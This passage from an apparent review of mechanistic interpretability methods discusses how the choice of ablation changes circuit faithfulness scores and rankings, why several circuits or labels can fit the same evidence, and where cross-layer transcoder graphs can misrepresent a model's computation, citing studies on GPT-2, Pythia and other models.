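Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M_a(x) is its output with the node fixed at a, and L measures the gap between them. In practice, the search starts with a at the node's average value and adjusts a by gradient descent.

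A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so this ablation deletes as much of that information as zeroing or mean ablation does. It never raises the loss more than they do, because the search could have chosen zero or the average as its constant. Resampling from an unrelated prompt means using many constants in turn, and their average loss cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any additional loss from the older methods must come from spoofing.

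On this account, spoofing causes most of the damage in ordinary ablations. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Ranking components by the loss from zeroing them would therefore mostly measure how much the zeros disrupt the model.

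They then searched for circuits, ablating everything outside each one. On the same task, the best circuit with 1,000 edges under optimal ablation had 88% less loss than the best under resampling, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 32% less than under counterfactual ablation, which takes values from a copy of the prompt with different names. A small circuit can therefore account for more of the behaviour than the older tests suggested. The paper also reports a circuit with 52% fewer edges than a comparable one from ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes. That reduction comes from a new search method, which the researchers tested with counterfactual ablation in this comparison, not from the optimal constants.

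Li and Janson also compared manual circuits with the best circuits from their search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the manual one on the Mary-and-John task, and 42% less on the greater-than task. Under the other ablations, even circuits smaller than the manual ones had 70 to 85% less loss. They take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as evidence for their method, because people chose the manual circuits after careful study and probably included the important parts. The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, since it uses the manual circuits to validate a test that researchers might want to use on those same circuits. The manual Mary-and-John circuit, at least, lacks heads that help produce many of the model's mistakes.

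A low loss is also weaker evidence for a circuit when the researcher has fitted the constants to the task. If "is" were the right answer to nearly every prompt, the constants could push the output towards "is", and the researcher might credit the circuit. The constants cannot do this for Mary and John, because the right name varies, but they can still make names in general more likely. Optimal ablation therefore determines which constant to use, but researchers must still decide what counts as part of the task. It also takes more work, because the best constants have to be fitted again for each candidate circuit.

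### When the ranking changes

The choice of ablation method would matter less if changing it shifted all circuits' scores together, because researchers could still tell which of two circuits was better. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used two ablations to score circuits from six search methods on the Mary-and-John task. One replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt, and the other replaced it with zeros.

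| Search method | Contrasting prompt | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 |

EAP and its two variants, which estimate each edge's effect from gradients, tie for first in one column. In the other, EAP-GP drops to fifth and CD-T, which traces relevant signals forward without gradients, comes first. The comparison used one random seed, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 1.000 to 0.217 is large. A circuit in Gemma-2 2B fell in the same way, from 1.000 to 0.244.

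Mean ablation can lower scores just as much for circuits found with other methods. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to concentrate a behaviour in few edges and tested the resulting circuits by ablating the other edges with values from corrupted prompts. When the test used averages instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits seemed more sensitive to the choice of ablation when a larger share of edges was ablated, so the small circuits that people can interpret would be the most affected.

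A poor circuit can also score well on an easy test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching, but the circuits were less satisfying. The paper uses mean ablation because it led to more complete circuits.

Some conclusions stay the same when the replacement value changes. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for the backup heads using zeros, averages, values from other prompts and random values of a similar size as replacements. Their double ablation scored at least 0.941 with all four, while ablating heads one at a time never scored above 0.753.

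### Preferring the worse of two circuits

These comparisons don't show which ranking is correct. To address this, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each circuit a second score for how often it reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. It then checks whether the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measure also does better on the second score.

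The researchers used fourteen tasks. Four came from earlier studies of trained language models: Mary-and-John, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion. The other ten used small models built to follow a known mechanism. Each task has a reference circuit, and the researchers made alternatives by replacing between one part and 75% of that circuit with the same number of parts from outside it. The circuits they compared were therefore always the same size, so neither could do better just by being larger.

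The first score is validation faithfulness, F. It is the average KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit on 100 prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

F(S) = −average of KL(model's output ‖ output of circuit S)

The second score, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model, including the model's mistakes, on 100 other prompts. For the greater-than task only, Q is instead the share of answers that are valid, meaning any year later than the first. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, the score misranks the pair when

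Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The researchers always calculated Q with resampling, but calculated F separately with resampling, averages and zeros. With resampling for both, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. On the greater-than task, the rate was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. With zeros, choosing circuits by F would have been no better than chance, and each wrong choice lost an average of 25.5 percentage points of Q.

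Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the reference circuit for the Mary and John task and edited versions of it, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of the pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

They also ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table shows the share of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks, with the average loss of Q in percentage points in brackets. The Edge-SP method learns which edges to keep.

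| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Even with resampling, F ranks the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, though the loss is usually only one or two points. Scoring circuits by logit differences or probability differences gave similar overall rates with resampling (16.4% and 17.6%), so changing the formula for F does not solve the problem.

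### Restoring some of the original signals

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from outside the circuit, and replacing those signals may disturb one circuit more than another, just as zeroing s blocked the node at the start of this section. If this is the cause, restoring some of the original signals should correct the ranking.

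They tested this on 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts, where the error led to a loss of at least 0.5 points. They restored the model's own signals on a random selection of edges outside the circuits, making the same change for both circuits in a pair. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other set. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a selection that corrected the ranking on both sets. They corrected 49 of the 50 pairs that F had misranked under resampling, so using activations from real prompts does not guarantee a suitable context.

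The figure of 96 is less decisive than it sounds, because each pair had up to 50 chances and needed only one success. Some selections also restored 80% of the groups of outside edges, which brings both circuits close to the complete model. The smallest selections are more informative. Restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the missing inputs to a single node, was enough for 60 pairs. But how strongly even this result supports the explanation depends on how often the same search would turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

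The researchers also point out that restored signals may carry information that the circuit could not compute alone. In that case, the missing edges might belong in the circuit, and the problem would be an incomplete circuit rather than a distorted context.

### A held-out measure that also uses resampling

Q is a better standard than F for one purpose, because it uses new prompts and counts actual answers. But the researchers can't observe a circuit working alone under normal conditions, so they also replace everything outside it to calculate Q. A circuit may get a high Q partly because it still works with activations from other prompts.

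This affects the comparison between replacement values, because Q uses the same kind of replacement as F with resampling but not F with zeros. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% could reflect a disagreement between zeros and resampling, without showing which is right. If Q also used zeros, F with zeros might have looked much better. The rise is strong evidence that the replacement value decides which circuit wins, but weaker evidence that resampling gives the right winner.

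The misranking rates under resampling avoid this problem but have others. F and Q measure different things. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of only 0.0008, yet its answer is wrong. If the model instead gives 90% and 10%, a circuit that gives 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.23 and the right answer. F and Q can therefore disagree without any distortion. Chance also matters, because a one-point gap in Q is a difference of one prompt in 100. Of the 2,879 reversals among edited circuits in the language-model tasks under resampling, 333 involve a gap in Q of at least five points, and those are much harder to explain as near-ties.

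Matching the model's answers is also a modest standard for a circuit. The reference circuits with known mechanisms reach 97 to 100% agreement, and larger edits generally lower Q, so the measure does detect damage. But the reference circuit for the docstring task agrees with its model only 34% of the time, so on that task Q mostly ranks circuits that fail to reproduce the model's answers. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Their study shows that F can pick the circuit that reproduces behaviour less well, but not whether that circuit also has the wrong nodes and so leads researchers to label parts that do little in the model.

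### Edges that the test adds to the circuit

When a circuit is tested by nodes, some of the performance attributed to it can come from edges that were not selected for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be, though its main question is whether different-looking circuits do the same job.

Suppose a search method selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps that edge and replaces the signal on the other 49. A source-level test keeps all 50 because at least one of them was selected. Most circuit studies use something like a source-level test, even when they publish a diagram of edges.

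The researchers used a task in which the model has to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They extracted circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions that differed in how common the words were. They then ran both tests on the core of edges that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 12% and 62% with the edge-level test and between 51% and 99% with the source-level test. The gap between the tests was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

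The 85-point increase is for the shared core, not a whole circuit. The core is incomplete by design, so additional edges have more room to help. In the four larger models, the whole circuits already recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, so a source-level test could not have raised their scores nearly as much. The result is still a serious warning, because a source-level test could make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

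Keeping the additional edges does not always raise the score. It lowered the score of the Mary-and-John circuit, presumably because some of those edges carry signals that work against the right name. A researcher therefore can't correct a node-based score by subtracting a typical amount, and has to ablate edges to test a claim about them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated their tests with other replacement values. Accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models when they used zeros. Their main conclusion, that edges found with rare words help almost as much with common ones, held with both averages and resampling. A comparison can therefore be less sensitive to the choice of ablation than the scores being compared.

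### What to report with a faithfulness score

The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, comes from a test that ablated heads rather than edges, kept the circuit's heads only at their specified token positions, left the MLP layers running, and took its averages from about seven sentences per template. Changing any of these details might change the result.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure of success and the reference texts as choices that papers often leave unstated. Zhang and colleagues go further and treat the ablation setting as part of what they evaluate. Whenever they score a circuit, they say what they replaced and where the new values came from. A report also needs to say whether the test ablated nodes or edges, and at which positions. It should give the size of the circuit, the spread across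 prompts, and the scores of the full model and the fully ablated one, since a percentage means little without those two scores.

Readers should also know whether the circuit search used the same replacement values as the test, because a search optimized for a high score under resampling tends to find circuits that perform well under resampling.

Benchmarks can remove some of the variation by fixing these choices. MIB provides a fixed second prompt for each original prompt, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, so every team replaces activations with values from the same source. This makes the scores comparable, but a different set of second prompts might still produce a different winner.

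The most useful addition is a second test with another kind of replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. The exact value matters less if two reasonable tests agree. If they disagree, the researcher has to say which task the circuit is supposed to perform, and whether that includes supplying the usual background signals.

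## Whether only one subgraph fits the evidence

Several circuits can pass the same two ablation tests, because more than one part of a network may be able to produce the behaviour. The same problem arises when researchers label nodes. If two descriptions of a node fit every experiment so far, the experiments support only what the descriptions have in common. Barez and colleagues count this among the field's main limits. A researcher who finds a computation that affects the output often cannot tell whether it is sufficient by itself or one of several mechanisms that produce the behaviour together.

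Having several explanations that fit the evidence matters more when they give conflicting accounts of how the network works than when they are minor variants of one account.

### Two nodes that copy the same input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network takes an input X that is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1.

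To test a circuit, we set every node outside it to 0. With only A intact, the output is A, which equals X, so the circuit {A} always matches the network. The circuits {B} and {A, B} also always match. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping the two nodes gives the same network.

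Setting single nodes to chosen values does separate the candidates. A circuit's output does not respond to changes in a node outside it, since that node stays at 0:

| Test | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row, so preferring small circuits had ruled out the only complete description. {A} would get the worst possible completeness score, as in the earlier case of two parallel circuits.

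If at least one candidate fits the network exactly, adding tests can shrink the set of candidates that do, but never enlarge it. The example is easy, though, because we know where both pathways are. In a large network, a spare pathway may work only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which nodes to change. When several circuits still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them. In the example, that would mean reporting that either pathway is enough, rather than publishing {A} as the circuit.

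### Counting every explanation in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm or in its location in the network.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

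In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons also have consistent readings. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

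An algorithm-first search started with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. It found 159 matches between neurons and gates with 100% interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

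These counts exaggerate the number of different explanations, because a perfect circuit with one unnecessary connection added counts as another circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a circuit had to produce only four correct outputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. A language model computes far more than four gates, so it may have fewer alternative explanations.

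Still, two algorithms passed even the stricter interchange test, although the mappings were simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that unrestricted mappings can fit even untrained networks. The problem also remained in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Circuits for rare and common words

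Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models, using the word-copying task described earlier. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more words, and the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They drew all the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that followed natural frequencies, and matched word lengths across the bands. They ran an automated search on three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

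In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for more common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Someone comparing the diagrams could easily conclude that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

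To test whether the edges found in only one condition were specialized for rare words, the researchers added them to the edges found in all five. Specialized edges should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where they were found and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the same band.

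Some of the edges that differed were also unnecessary. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The core discussed in the previous section, which has only the edges found in all five, did much worse. This is probably because many edges can substitute for one another and each search keeps a different selection. Repeating the search within one band supports this explanation. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples as on its own.

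The researchers also ran interchange tests, copying the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, both within and across word-frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was near the end of most models (layer 23 of 24 in one of them). By then, the residual stream at the last token probably contains most of the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had reached the answer by different routes.

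A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. One cue at the start of the prompt meant the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs.

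The same search and transfer tests distinguished the two mechanisms in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges on average, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the method can detect different mechanisms, at least when they use different kinds of components. It might miss a subtler difference, such as two bands using the same edge at different token positions.

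The researchers call this result "phantom specialization", and the evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words is good. But the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, because the gap did not appear on a verb-agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger. Edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the performance on that task too.

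### When the wording of a task changes

Other differences between circuits do affect what the circuits can do. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the grammar, such as from active to passive, and others added a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences or changed the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested whether each circuit stayed faithful on a related variant.

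| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 136 pairs** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs in the "neither" column are the best evidence of different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. One circuit may contain everything the other needs and more, as the rare-word circuits seem to, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Faithfulness can drop a lot between variants. In Qwen, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

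Overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred only one way, and 45% for pairs that failed both ways.

Rai and colleagues also showed the opposite problem, in which one circuit contains two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The researchers then ran a single search on an equal mixture of both tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits on their own tasks. About 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. A researcher who saw only the high scores might have looked for a single algorithm and mislabeled the circuit's nodes.

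Differences in wording can divide circuits even more sharply. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement sentences. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost never between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase it in endless ways.

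The Pythia results show that low overlap alone can't establish this, but the pattern here is much clearer than the difference between 38.5% and 36.6%. Search noise is also an unlikely explanation. Circuits can change when researchers draw new sentences from the same templates, and better edge scoring reduced that variation in several tests, but this kind of noise would not neatly sort the templates into two groups. Transfer tests between the groups would show whether the circuits also function differently.

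Comparing internal representations can also help show whether different circuits mean that models work differently. On the Mary-and-John task, Sun and Toneva measured an average similarity of 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families, so in this case the difference in structure seems to reflect a real difference in how the models work.

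### When researchers choose different settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) kept the model and task fixed and varied how the researcher searches for a circuit. It ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published code, such as the ablation, search objective and scoring measure, on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's criterion. The median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, so two researchers could easily publish contradictory accounts of where the model does the task.

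Unlike the Pythia circuits, these did not seem to perform the same function. Two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

This casts some doubt on Bayat Makou and colleagues' result that circuits in the four larger Pythia models agreed on 78 to 93% of individual prompts. Two circuits that were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% of prompts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The transfer tests are therefore better evidence that the Pythia circuits serve the same function.

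Mahale's circuits are also less direct evidence that competing circuits can pass the same test, because many of them passed different tests. As the previous section explained, the ablation partly decides what task the circuit has to do. In addition, 52% of the circuits came from one lenient scoring measure, and a third had only ten edges. Differences in size explain much of the disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers were most involved, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches find something real, but a published circuit depends heavily on choices that another competent researcher might make differently.

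### Different levels or rival claims

Some philosophers and interpretability researchers reply that we shouldn't expect a single explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are correct, and the question being asked determines which is more useful. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

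This reply works when two explanations differ only in detail. "It sorts the list" and "it sorts the list in descending order" can both be true of a sorting network that Sun and Toneva built. But the reply doesn't reconcile explanations that conflict at the same level, which are the only ones Méloux and colleagues count as incompatible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two positions by holding that researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, but that which explanation best answers those questions is a matter of fact.

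Two labels for a node are rivals if they imply different results for some intervention. The neuron with activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is an example. Suppose one researcher labels it OR and another labels it AND. Both think that the network computes XOR as "OR but not AND", and that another neuron supplies the missing gate. Two swaps can settle the matter:

| Input | Normal output | Neuron's value taken from | Output if the label is OR | Output if the label is AND |
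|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

If the first swap leaves the output at 0 and the second changes it to 0, the label OR passes the test and the label AND fails it. If both swaps change the output, the later neurons respond to all three levels of activation. In that case, the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and each label describes only part of what it does.

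Swaps like these did not distinguish the two XOR algorithms, since both had matches with 100% interchange accuracy. For such ties, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also show that the parts it leaves out make no causal difference. In the two-node network, {A} fails this requirement because setting B to 1 can change the output.

Two competing labels for a head may also imply the same behavior on every prompt in one dataset but different behavior on other text. Ordinary text revealed the difference between the old and new labels for L10H7, the copy suppression head, which more Mary-and-John sentences would not have done.

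If two explanations imply the same result for every possible intervention on every input, no experiment can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Few disputes about circuit labels have reached that point, because researchers can set any node to any value but have usually tried only a small share of the interventions that might distinguish the labels.

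## Whether better units bring labels and interventions into line

A label can fail because the researcher described the node badly or because no short description would fit it. If a node helps to close parentheses and also responds to casual exclamations, a label that mentions only one of these roles will miss some of the tokens that change when the node is ablated. Many mismatches might therefore disappear if each node did only one thing. The study of five prompts in GPT-2 small suggested cross-layer transcoders as a better source of nodes. Researchers at OpenAI have instead trained models with very few connections, and others argue that a network's own neurons are good enough.

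### Building a cross-layer transcoder graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the Dallas graph:

1. **Train a substitute for the MLP layers.** Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing all the MLP outputs with few active features.
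2. **Run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention.** The attention weights and the rescaling factors keep the values they have on that prompt.
3. **Add error nodes.** Each one holds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, at one layer and token position.
4. **Calculate the edges** between active features, tokens, error nodes and output logits.
5. **Prune the graph**, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.

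The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s → t) is the sum over all direct paths from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. With attention frozen, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one source has an activation of 3 and a w of 0.5, a second has an activation of 2 and a w of −0.25, and an error node adds 0.4. The target's input is then 3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) + 0.4 = 1.4, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

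Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

### Why an exact match can still mislead

The substitute matches every activation and logit of the original model on the chosen prompt only because it includes the frozen values and error nodes. Without them, the largest transcoder in an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's top token on half of a set of prompts that the model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

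That match doesn't hold under interventions. Suppose part of an MLP layer doubles its input, but the transcoder only copies it. If the input is 3, the MLP outputs 6, the transcoder outputs 3, and the error node adds the missing 3. If an intervention then lowers the input to 1, the MLP outputs 2, but the transcoder and error node together output 1 + 3 = 4, because the error node stays fixed at 3. The graph therefore implies that the output drops by 2, when the MLP's output actually drops by 4.

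The graph also shows only features that are active on the prompt. Ablating a feature may activate another that it was suppressing, and the second feature may promote tokens that couldn't be predicted from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem in questions about famous people. Features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, which therefore don't appear in the graph by default.

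### Testing the substitute against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues first tested individual links. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The graph's influence scores for these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect one another. But the test compared only the sizes of effects, so it can't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes features that promote others from features that suppress them. As in the Claude experiments, holding the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers also makes some of the agreement almost automatic.

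They then compared the substitute and the original as a whole by making the same change at one token position in both and measuring how the activations in later layers responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 leaves at least 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the real change unexplained, so most of the error at this stage comes from the difference in direction.

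The discrepancies grew substantially with each further layer. The size of the response could become badly wrong, and more so with larger dictionaries, perhaps because the substitute model keeps its rescaling factors fixed. The researchers froze attention in both models, so the test leaves out any disagreement that would arise if attention responded to the change.

The success of their published interventions seems to conflict with this, partly because those interventions test much coarser claims. The researchers usually change a whole supernode over the range of layers that gives the largest effect, then check whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs imply far more detailed predictions than these experiments test.

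The natural comparison is a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer. Both kinds in the table had 10 million features and came from the 18-layer model. The first three rows describe graphs for single example prompts.

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the output traceable to the prompt without error nodes | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Share of important nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens | 0.80 | 0.78 |
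| Average number of steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Direction of the response to a change | Similar | Similar |
| Squared error one layer later | Higher | Lower |
| Growth of that error over several layers | Slightly slower | Slightly faster |

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter and reduce the role of error nodes, but it is unclear whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions any better.

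### When a shorter path leaves out a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example where the shorter path is wrong. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its first layer checks whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer checks whether both answers are yes. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

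The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features wrote the outputs of both layers directly from the inputs, like entries in a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced the network perfectly, but it had to keep the second step because its first-layer features could not write to the second layer.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors. Giving an active feature a second vector of equal length multiplies that combined length by only √2, or about 1.41. Activating another feature of the same size would increase the penalty more.

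The same thing may happen in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different projects.

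Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the general objection that if matching outputs is the test of a substitute, any two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs pass equally well, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. The main reply, which they also give, is that in the Dallas experiment the researchers changed the transcoder's features but read the answer from the original model. If a substitute misdescribed the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the features still belong to the transcoder.

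The two-layer network shows how a graph can omit a step and still match an intervention on the original network. Suppose a researcher suppresses a feature that writes to both layers, changing both layers' outputs at once. The original network's answer changes as the graph implies, even though the graph has no link from the first layer's output to the second layer. To expose the missing link, the researcher has to change only the first layer's output and let the second layer respond. The original network's answer still changes, but the graph implies that it should stay the same. Measuring effects in the original network is therefore a strong check only if the intervention lets the next step respond.

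### Labels for transcoder features

A transcoder could follow the right steps and still have features that are easy to mislabel. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found neurons that raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of years before it.

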